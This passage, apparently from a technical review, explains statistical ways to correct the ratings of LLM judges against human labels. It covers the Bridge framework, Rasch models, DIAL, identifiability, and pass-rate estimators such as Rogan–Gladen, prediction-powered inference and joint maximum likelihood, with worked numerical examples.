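Subtracting a fixed number of points would therefore not correct this judge. Averaging its ratings as if the steps between them were equal can even reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose all of model A's answers have a latent score of −0.5, while half of model B's have −4 and half have 3. People would rate B higher on average (2.91 to A's 2.78), but the judge would rate A higher (3.42 to B's 3.13), even though the judge differs from people only by a constant leniency on the latent scale. Rating more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. *Accounting for Bias Enables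 Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general objection to leaderboards that average ordered ratings.

### Bridge

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, fit people's and a judge's ratings together. Their framework, Bridge, gives each side its own cutoffs and links the two latent scores with a line:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features

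The features are measurable properties of the answer, such as its length. The coefficient γ is how much a feature shifts the judge's score when the human score stays the same. A β of 2 means the judge's scores are twice as spread out as human scores.

Neither the human's nor the judge's latent score is observed directly, but Maia Polo and colleagues recover the judge's from its probability for each possible rating, a method they call the "logit trick". If the judge gives only a rating, they read the token probabilities. If it reasons first, the token probabilities reflect only that one line of reasoning, so they run the judge 50 times and count how often each rating comes up. They then add a small constant, such as 0.01, to each probability and rescale to avoid infinite scores.

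The second step finds the scores and cutoffs that best reproduce these probabilities. Suppose a judge rates an answer low, middle or high with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Bridge fixes the lowest cutoff at zero, so a 10% chance of "low" implies a score of 2.20. The 40% chance of "middle" or lower then puts the upper cutoff at 1.79. A second answer with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% would have a score of 0.85 and put the upper cutoff at 1.69. Because the judge can have only one upper cutoff, Bridge searches for the scores and cutoff that minimise the total absolute difference between the model's probabilities and the judge's. In Maia Polo and colleagues' tests, the remaining difference averaged less than 4 percentage points for every judge.

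The third step uses the human-labelled set. Rearranging the equation gives

human score = (judge's score − γ × features) / β

The ordered logit model gives a probability for each observed human rating under any choice of β, γ and the human cutoffs, so Maia Polo and colleagues can estimate these parameters by maximum likelihood.

### A two-level example

With only two ratings, accept and reject, the judge's score is simply the logit of its probability of accepting. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 90% chance, which is a score of 2.20, and that the fit has produced β = 2 and a human cutoff of 0.5. The human score is 2.20/2 = 1.10, and the predicted chance that a person accepts the answer is

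sigmoid(1.10 − 0.5) = 65%

This is Platt scaling with *a* = 1/β = 0.5 and *b* equal to minus the cutoff, or −0.5. With two ratings and no features, Bridge always reduces to Platt scaling. The earlier fit to 100 answers, with *a* = 0.47 and *b* = −0.19, corresponds to β = 2.1 and a cutoff of 0.19.

Features allow two answers with the same rating from the judge to get different corrections. Suppose length has a γ of −0.4 per standard deviation, so the judge scores long answers lower than people do:

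| Length of the answer | Judge's probability | Human score | Predicted human acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 90% | 0.90 | 60% |
| Average | 90% | 1.10 | 65% |
| One standard deviation above average | 90% | 1.30 | 69% |

The fit also provides confidence intervals. The more sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak, the smaller the standard errors, and an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. This method relies on a large human-labelled set. In the example with 100 answers, β has a standard error of about 1.04, so its interval runs from 0.1 to 4.2. But β is 1/*a*, and converting the ends of the interval for *a* gives a range from 1.1 to more than 50. The two intervals differ because 100 labels are too few for the method, and β could be almost anything above 1.

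For judges that reason before rating, the theory also requires the number of runs per answer to grow faster than the number of human labels. Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 runs per answer and thousands of labels to estimate γ, so their intervals for these judges may be too narrow.

### Results with 20 to 320 labels

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges. They read token probabilities from three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and sampled ratings from three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2). One set of human labels came from BigGen Bench, where people had rated about 2,780 answers on a five-point scale. The other set covered 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers or declare a tie.

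They fitted Bridge without features to 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels, and repeated each test with ten random splits of the data. Averaged over the six judges, the corrected ratings were consistently better than the raw ones in log score, calibration error and accuracy. They also tried adding up to 80 human-rated examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, which helped only slightly.

They also compared Bridge with an ordinary logistic regression that predicts the human rating from the judge's raw probabilities. Bridge was never worse and was clearly better on BigGen Bench, probably because it has fewer parameters. On a five-point scale, Bridge estimates only four cutoffs and β, while the regression estimates about 20 coefficients and doesn't use the order of the ratings. With 20 labels, the regression has only about one label per coefficient.

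The basic correction produced most of the improvement in log score, though adding features improved it further on both sets. Someone who has a few dozen labels and isn't interested in why the judge's ratings differ from human ratings can leave the features out.

### Do judges undervalue length?

Using the full data, Maia Polo and colleagues looked for features that judges and people weigh differently. They started with 47, combined the ones that were strongly correlated, and allowed for the number of tests. Length had a negative coefficient for all six judges on both sets, which they interpret as a preference for brevity relative to people. These are the significant coefficients on Chatbot Arena, per standard deviation of each feature:

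| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

This seems to contradict earlier work. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a language-model judge, corrects its results on the assumption that judges favour long answers. Katoch and colleagues estimated a positive length effect of 0.16 logits per standard deviation (95% interval 0.06 to 0.27) in GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They showed judges pairs of answers with equal content, one of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. GPT-4o-mini,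 which has a length coefficient of −1.02 in the table above, preferred the longer answer every time.

The findings are compatible because the studies use different standards of comparison. Suppose that extra length adds 0.6 to people's scores and 0.3 to the judge's. The judge then favours long answers by 0.3, which is 0.3 less than people do. Bridge measures only the difference between the judge and people. Xu and colleagues measured the judge's own preference for length. Katoch and colleagues did too, but they did not hold the content fixed, so part of their effect may come from longer answers being better.

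The negative coefficients could also come from errors in the judge's ratings of individual answers. Bridge assumes that the judge's score depends only on the human score and the listed features, so it doesn't account for such errors. Suppose that each standard deviation of length adds 0.5 to the human score, and that the judge's score is the human score plus a random error with the same variance as the part of the human score that length doesn't explain. This judge values length exactly as people do. But because its score is noisy, the best prediction of the human score is half the judge's score plus 0.25 for each standard deviation of length. Bridge would therefore estimate β = 2 and γ = −0.5, wrongly indicating that the judge prefers brevity. Running the judge more often wouldn't help if it misjudges the same answers each time.

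If noise were the cause, a less accurate judge's coefficients would all be larger by the same factor. The table nearly fits this pattern. GPT-4o-mini's three coefficients are 1.9 to 2.0 times GPT-4.1's, Prometheus-v2's are 2.2 to 2.5 times, and Llama's are 3.0 to 3.4 times. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similarity between judges to shared training data and methods. It could equally come from the human labels, which all six judges share. People on Chatbot Arena seem to like long and engaging answers, and any judge that measures their preferences imperfectly will leave some of that taste unexplained.

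Among answers that the judge scored the same, people preferred the longer ones. A correction to the judge's ratings can use this pattern whatever its cause, but the coefficients don't establish that judges dislike length.

### Tests with a wrong model

Maia Polo and colleagues tested how Bridge copes when its equation is wrong. They simulated judges whose scores contained an additional squared term and fitted the usual straight line:

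| Strength of the squared term | Error in β (true value 1) | Error in γ (true values 1) | Error in predicted human probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 7.7 points |
| 5 | 24.96 | 0.35 | 11.7 points |

The estimates of γ barely worsened until the distortion was extreme, while those of β became useless with much less distortion. But the simulated features were unrelated to the human scores. When human scores don't depend on a feature such as length, a noisy judge produces no false effect for that feature, so this test could not have revealed the problem described above.

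A second check built a known bias into a real judge. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini's ratings in place of human ones, then subtracted each of three formatting features from its latent scores in turn. Each time, the corresponding coefficient fell by exactly 1.00. This was guaranteed, because subtracting a feature from the left side of the equation is the same as lowering its γ by 1, so the result confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about the method.

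In the third and more informative check, GPT-4o-mini was told in the prompt to mark down answers with certain formatting. When the instruction concerned headers, the coefficient for headers was −1.01 (standard error 0.71) and the coefficient for lists was −3.06. The judge may have applied the instruction to lists as well, or the fit may have confused the two features because they tend to occur together. Either way, someone who read the coefficients without knowing the prompt would have attributed the lower ratings to lists.

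### The many-facet Rasch model

Bridge compares one judge with people. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, puts many raters and many questions on one scale. For two neighbouring ratings,

log(probability of the higher / probability of the lower) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Difficulty belongs to the question or criterion, severity to the rater, and the threshold to the step between the two ratings. If quality is 1 and difficulty and threshold are both zero, a rater with a severity of 0 has odds of 2.7 to 1 of choosing the higher rating, and a rater with a severity of 1 has even odds. The basic model has no equivalent of β, so it can represent a judge that is harsh (high severity) or lenient (low severity), but not one that keeps its ratings within a narrow range.

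In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the latent-score model to compare nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with thousands of human raters of hate speech. The human raters had answered ten questions about each social media comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds.

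All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they tended to give higher ratings. A higher rating on this scale means more hateful, so the models over-predicted hatefulness. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

A single severity per model was too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate adjustment for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. Relative to their overall severity, the models were more likely to call a comment hate speech but generally less likely to agree that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Subtracting a model's average leniency would therefore improve its answers to some questions and worsen its answers to others.

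Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe. Their odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. A severity estimated with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

The thresholds also provide a check on the scale, because they should rise from one step to the next. If the step from 3 to 4 is easier than the step from 2 to 3, then 3 is never the most likely rating, and the scale has fewer working levels than it appears to have. For the three most extreme questions, the models' thresholds were in no consistent order, even though the models agreed well with one another on most questions. High agreement between judges is therefore no evidence that the steps of their scale are equal, or even in the right order.

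### Comparisons between two answers

Judges often choose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, and the order of presentation can affect their choice. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each judge an order effect:

logit(probability of choosing A) = A's score − B's score ± order effect

The order effect is added when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second. Suppose A's score is 0.5 higher than the other answer's and the judge has an order effect of 1 in favour of the first answer. The judge chooses A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% of the time when A comes second. The usual remedy is to average the two orders, which gives 60%, close to the 62% expected without an order effect. But with an order effect of 3, the average would be only 52%, and the judge would look almost indifferent.

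DIAL estimates a consensus score for each competing model from many judges' choices, then relates these scores to human ratings. Its simplest version assumes that the human scores are a multiple of the consensus scores. For 20 models, only the multiplier has to be estimated from human choices, instead of 19 numbers. The expected excess log loss is roughly the number of estimated parameters divided by twice the number of human comparisons. With 200 comparisons, that is about 0.0475 using human data alone and 0.0025 using the consensus scores.

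If the consensus is wrong, the advantage disappears as human labels accumulate, because the error from the consensus doesn't shrink. If that error adds 0.01 to the log loss, the consensus method is better up to 900 human comparisons and worse after that. DIAL's adaptive version therefore weights the two kinds of data according to how well the result predicts human choices left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges. On Chatbot Arena, scores estimated from human choices alone were not always finite with fewer than 800 comparisons, because a model that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. DIAL produced rankings close to the human one from much smaller samples. When the researchers used only 2,000 of the judges' verdicts, the judges' consensus was unreliable. More human labels then improved the adaptive version of DIAL but barely improved the version that relied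 entirely on the consensus. A simpler method, which ranks the models from the human choices and then adjusts the judges' consensus scores to follow that ranking, did about as well as DIAL when there was enough human data to use it.

### Linear corrections of the marks

A simpler approach skips the latent scale and predicts the human mark directly:

human mark = intercept + slope × judge's mark + random error

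Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fits this line by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior expectation that the intercept is near 0 and the slope near 1. Morandi reads a positive intercept as harshness and a slope far below 1 as compression towards the middle, but either reading can be wrong. With an intercept of 1.5 and a slope of 0.5, the correction raises a mark of 1 to 2, leaves a 3 unchanged and lowers a 5 to 4. This judge's marks are too spread out, and it is not harsh overall. A judge that compressed the human marks, without much noise, would need a slope above 1.

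Morandi tested the method on an artificial judge, made by distorting GPT-4's scores with a formula, and used the original scores in place of human ones. The judge's scores were 0.71 points too low on average. With 100 labelled examples, the correction reduced that gap to less than 0.04 points and the average error of individual scores from 0.74 to 0.36. With 1,500 examples the average error was still 0.36, because the correction was a straight line and couldn't fit the curve in the formula. A neural network that could fit the curve reduced the error to 0.32.

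Treating marks as ordinary numbers can also produce predictions outside the rating scale. With 100 examples, the fitted line had an intercept of 1.10 and a slope of 0.86, so it turns a mark of 5 into 5.4 on a scale that ends at 5. An ordered logit model can't produce an out-of-range prediction, because it predicts a probability for each of the five ratings.

The Bayesian version is most useful when a judge marks by many sets of criteria and each has few human labels. A hierarchical model pulls its estimate of the judge's leniency on each set towards the average across sets, most strongly where labels are few. Murphy's penalty works in much the same way for sources of forecasting questions. Suppose leniency averages 0.5 points across sets, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the error in individual marks has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the labels for a new set suggest a leniency of 1.0,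 the model estimates 0.82 with five labels and 0.97 with 50. Morandi describes this pooling but tested only one set of criteria, so its benefit for real judges remains unmeasured.

### What ratings alone can't reveal

A model is *identifiable* if different parameter values always predict different data. When it isn't, some values predict the same data, and no amount of data can show which of them is right. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, a difference of 1 logit. The judge would produce this rate if the long answer were better by 1 logit, or if the two were equally good and the judge added 1 logit for length.

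Xu and colleagues prove that the problem persists with any number of answers and comparisons. If each answer has its own quality score and a fixed length, adding any multiple of each answer's length to its score and subtracting the same multiplier from the judge's weight on length leaves every predicted probability unchanged. They confirmed in 48 sets of real verdicts that this shift does not change the likelihood, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

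Software will still return an answer if the model includes a prior, because the prior determines which of several equally good fits it returns. The usual prior in effect assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so the fit treats any part of the judge's preferences that correlates with length as bias. When that assumption was right, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers among 30. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. The strongest judges gained nothing from the correction because they had little bias to remove.

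The same problem affects estimates of judges' overall leniency. In the Rasch model, adding 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to the quality of all the work doesn't change the predicted ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a study that fitted separate Rasch models to people's and language models' ratings of the same summaries. Separate fits can show which judges are harsher than others, but not, by themselves, whether the judges as a group are more lenient than people. Sachdeva and Boudol could make that comparison because they first fixed the scale with human ratings.

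Using more judges doesn't remove the need for outside information. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from 11 to 20 small judges without any human labels, while allowing for preferences that the judges share. The method analyses which judges' scores rise and fall together and splits the pattern into several hidden factors. This analysis doesn't show what each factor represents or which end of it is "good", so CARE by default treats the strongest shared factor as quality. If the judges shared a preference for length that was stronger than their ability to recognise quality, CARE would treat length as quality. A few human ratings can show which factor is quality, and the paper suggests using them when the default rule is in doubt.

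The rule mostly worked in tests. On six sets of graded work, CARE's scores were closer to the reference marks than those of any other method tested. The largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is over a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine graded marks. The improvement over a simple average on the same data was 9%.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to obtain the missing information. One is to collect at least ten trusted labels for each judge and task, and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. The other is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality by design, so any difference between verdicts measures how length affects the judge's ratings.

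The second method works only if people are indifferent between the two versions. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that if people also prefer the longer one, removing the judge's preference moves its ratings away from human ratings. Having people rate both versions too would measure their preference for length separately from the judge's.

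## How can an average score be corrected with a few human labels?

Often a developer only wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would accept, and doesn't need a corrected rating for each one. If the developer has thousands of verdicts from a judge and a couple of hundred from people, the two sets together are enough to estimate that share without a latent score for each answer.

### What a judge's errors do to a pass rate

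A judge accepts some outputs rightly and some wrongly. If θ is the true share of acceptable outputs, then

judged rate = θ × true positive rate + (1 − θ) × (1 − true negative rate)

With a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25%, typical of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, the formula gives:

| True rate | Judged rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | +75.0 points |
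| 50% | 85.5% | +35.5 points |
| 80% | 91.8% | +11.8 points |
| 92% | 94.3% | +2.3 points |
| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 points |

The judged rate is too high whenever wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections. For this judge, the two are equal at a true rate of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.04), or about 95%, and above that the judged rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, for which the two are equal at a true rate of 75%.

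The formula is a straight line with a slope of

*J* = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Here it is 0.21, so a model that improves by 10 points appears to improve by only 2.1.

Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks the reported margin of error without removing the error itself, so the wrong figure looks precise. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which 95% intervals from a regression on 90%-accurate labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. High agreement between the judge and people doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is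 probably because even a small systematic difference can be statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

### A worked dataset

Suppose that people have labelled 200 outputs, chosen at random, and that the judge has marked the same 200:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Unacceptable | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

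The judge has also marked 10,000 outputs that have no human labels and accepted 9,000 of them, so its uncorrected rate is 90%. The human labels alone give a rate of 80%. The estimated true positive rate is 154/160 = 0.9625, the true negative rate is 10/40 = 0.25, and *J* is 0.2125.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The most direct correction solves the judged-rate formula for θ:

θ = (judged rate + true negative rate − 1) / *J*

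= (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.2125 = 0.706

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The regression that Jain and colleagues used is based on the same equation, applied to many judges at once.

Dividing by 0.2125 multiplies any error in the numerator by almost five. If the judge had rejected 11 of the 40 unacceptable outputs instead of 10, the estimate would have been 73.7% instead of 70.6%.

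When a judge can give more than two ratings, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table showing how often the judge gives each rating to outputs of each true rating. They tested this on 1,000 simulated conference papers with six possible ratings. The simulated judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced that average to 265. The table requires enough human labels for every rating, including the rare ones.

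### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, doesn't estimate the error rates. It measures the judge's signed gap on the labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's average on the others. On the 200 labelled outputs the judge accepted 92% and people accepted 80%, a gap of 12 points, so

θ = 0.90 − (0.92 − 0.80) = 0.78

The same subtraction works for marks on any numerical scale. It can also be written as the human average plus an adjustment:

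θ = 0.80 + (0.90 − 0.92) = 0.78

In this form, the judge's only contribution is that it accepted 2 points fewer of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones. A version called PPI++ multiplies this difference by a weight λ:

θ = 0.80 + λ × (0.90 − 0.92)

Setting the weight λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen independently of the human labels, and derives the λ with the smallest variance.

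### Joint maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood can estimate θ and the two error rates together, from the labelled and unlabelled outputs at once. Let TPR and TNR be the judge's true positive and true negative rates, and *P* the judged rate from the formula above. Each labelled output falls into one of four cells, and each unlabelled one is simply accepted or rejected, so the log-likelihood is

154 log(θ × TPR) + 6 log(θ × (1 − TPR))

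+ 30 log((1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)) + 10 log((1 − θ) × TNR)

+ 9,000 log *P* + 1,000 log(1 − *P*)

Chen and colleagues search for the peak numerically, but a change of variables gives it exactly. Let *A* be the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable, and *B* the share of rejected outputs that are. The probability that an output is both acceptable and accepted is θ × TPR, but it is also *P* × *A*. The other three cells can be rewritten in the same way, and the log-likelihood becomes

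9,184 log *P* + 1,016 log(1 − *P*)

+ 154 log *A* + 30 log(1 − *A*)

+ 6 log *B* + 10 log(1 − *B*)

Each line is now a separate coin-tossing problem, whose solution is the observed frequency:

*P* = 9,184/10,200 = 0.9004

*A* = 154/184 = 0.8370

*B* = 6/16 = 0.3750

The true rate combines the acceptable outputs among those the judge accepted and those it rejected:

θ = *P* × *A* + (1 − *P*) × *B* = 0.7536 + 0.0374 = 0.791

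In effect, the method replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the average human label for outputs that got that verdict. For graded marks, one can likewise replace each of the judge's ratings with the average human mark for outputs that got that rating. Chen and colleagues derive this general version from the theory of efficient estimation.

### Why the answers differ

All of these estimates are the PPI++ formula with different weights. The best weight for this dataset is 0.45, which gives exactly the maximum-likelihood answer. The Rogan–Gladen estimate corresponds to a weight of 1/*J*, or 4.71.

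| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | – | 90.0% | 0.3 points | 89.4–90.6% |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 80.0% | 2.8 points | 74.5–85.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, or PPI++ with the best weight | 0.45 | 79.1% | 2.7 points | 73.8–84.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 78.0% | 2.9 points | 72.3–83.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.71 | 70.6% | 10.8 points | 49.4–91.8% |

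The judge accepted 92% of the labelled outputs and 90% of the rest, and the methods handle this gap differently. With 200 labelled outputs, the 92% has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The Rogan–Gladen estimator nevertheless treats all of it as a real difference in quality. Since the judge's acceptance rate changes by only about a fifth as much as the true rate, the estimator converts the 2-point drop in acceptance into a true rate 9.4 points lower on the unlabelled outputs.

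Maximum likelihood also uses the fact that people accepted 80% of a random sample, which the Rogan–Gladen estimator does not use. The resulting estimate is a weighted average, with 90.4% of the weight on the human figure of 80% and 9.6% on the Rogan–Gladen figure of 70.6%. Fitting all the data together also changes the estimate of the judge's true negative rate from 25% to 29.8% and of its true positive rate from 96.3% to 95.3%.

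### Confidence intervals

An interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate has to allow for three sources of chance: the judged rate, which comes from *n* unlabelled outputs, and the two error rates, which come from *m*₁ acceptable and *m*₀ unacceptable labelled outputs. The variance is approximately

[ *P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

For the worked dataset, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000009, 0.000405 and 0.000112. More than three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 40 unacceptable outputs and less than 2% from the 10,000 unlabelled ones, so running the judge on more outputs would hardly reduce it.

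Lee and colleagues adjust this formula for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts of accepted and rejected outputs. The adjusted interval for the worked dataset runs from 54% to 92%. In simulations with 200 labels and a judge with a 90% true positive rate and a 70% true negative rate, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

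The method also worked on real votes from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95 to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

One can narrow the interval by choosing how many acceptable and unacceptable outputs to label. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about ten of each, then setting

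*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/judged rate − 1) × √((1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR))

For the worked dataset, the rule gives about 66 unacceptable and 134 acceptable outputs, and lowers the standard error from 10.8 to 9.3 points. The rule assumes that both of the judge's rates are near 100%, which is far from true here. Minimising the variance directly gives 97 unacceptable and 103 acceptable outputs, with a standard error of 8.8 points.

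But nobody knows which outputs are unacceptable until a person has looked at them. If a fifth of the outputs are unacceptable, finding 97 of them takes about 485 human labels, and an estimate from those labels alone, without any judge, would have a standard error of only 1.8 points. The strategy makes more sense when a suitable collection of good and bad outputs already exists, but the true rate can't be estimated from a mix that someone chose, so the versions of prediction-powered inference and maximum likelihood shown above would no longer be valid.

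### How many labels is a judge worth?

The gain from a judge depends mainly on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

ρ² = *J*² × θ(1 − θ) / (*P*(1 − *P*))

With a random labelled set and unlimited unlabelled outputs, maximum likelihood has 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human labels alone, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that variance. *Effective sample size*, the measure used by *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), expresses the result as the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

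| ρ² | 100 labels with maximum likelihood | 100 labels with Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 |

The figures in each row differ by exactly 100 because maximum likelihood adds the information in the human labels to that in the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In the worked dataset, ρ² is 0.098, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much information as 21 more human labels would.

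Ordinary prediction-powered inference falls between the two but can do worse than human labels alone. It helps only if the share of acceptable outputs is at least 50 percentage points higher among accepted outputs than among rejected ones. In the worked dataset the difference is 46 points (83.7% against 37.5%), so the method's standard error is slightly larger than that of human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues prove the same ordering for large samples: maximum likelihood and optimally weighted PPI++ tie for most precise, followed by ordinary prediction-powered inference and then Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's true positive and true negative rates were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

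They also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the human-labelled set. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for the efficient methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The comparison doesn't include intervals from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models, the usual binomial formula would have given widths of about 0.23 to 0.26. So the judges seem to have added no precision, which isn't surprising given that *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46.

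A small average error doesn't show that a judge is useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate occupational tasks, replaced the judge with a constant based on the human scores and still got an average error near zero. The better test is whether the corrected interval is narrower than the one from the human labels alone.

A model's verdicts can make an estimate based on a few human labels more precise. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used PPI++ to estimate what share of the top four results of a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries the standard error was 4.45 points, and adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as precise as using 48 human-labelled queries alone. About 3,000 unlabelled queries would have done almost as well, as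 expected in theory, since 100 unlabelled outputs for every labelled one already give 99% of the possible reduction in variance. The 60,000 verdicts cost $946, so 3,000 would have cost about $47.

With very few labels, the weight λ is uncertain, and a bad estimate can cancel the gain. Arawjo therefore pulls λ towards a more stable value and will not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2, criteria that the judge in the worked dataset would fail.

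### Constraining the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood uses much of the information in the data to estimate the judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much knowing those rates would help. With known rates and *r* unlabelled outputs for every labelled one, the variance would be the human-only variance divided by 1 + *r*ρ². In the worked dataset, *r* is 50 and the divisor is 5.9, so the standard error would fall from 2.8 to about 1.2 points.

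The rates are uncertain, so Shen and colleagues restrict each to a plausible range and maximise the joint likelihood within those limits. They count a failure as the positive case, which reverses the terms used here. Their true positive rate is the share of failures that the judge catches, which is called the true negative rate above. Their false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge rejects.

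Each range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. In the worked dataset, the judge catches 10 of 40 failures, which gives a range of about 19 to 34%. It wrongly rejects 6 of 160 acceptable outputs, which gives a range of about 2.6 to 6.2%. The unconstrained fit put these rates at 29.8% and 4.7%, both inside their ranges, so the constraints leave the estimate at 79.1%. They matter only when the unconstrained fit would move a rate far from its value in the labelled outputs, which is more likely with few labels.

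A wrong constraint can bias the estimate. If someone fixed both error rates in the worked dataset but set the rate of wrong rejections 1 point too high, the estimated failure rate would be about 3 points too low, and more data wouldn't correct it. Constraining the error rates to ranges estimated from the data reduces this risk, but it uses the same labels twice, once to set the limits and once in the likelihood. The theory that Shen and colleagues present covers only fixed values.

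In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is about what 10% more labels would achieve. A stratified version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and fits separate rates for each group. It lowered the error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, so letting the judge's reliability vary between groups seems to matter more than the constraints themselves.

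### When the labelled and unlabelled outputs differ

So far the labelled outputs have been a random sample of the same population as the others. Teams often break this assumption by reusing labels from an older model or an easier set of questions. Suppose the judge's error rates stay the same but only 50% of the new outputs are acceptable. The judge would accept 85.6% of them, and the old labels would give these estimates:

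| Method | Estimate (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 85.6% |
| Human labels alone | 80.0% |
| Maximum likelihood | 77.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50.0% |

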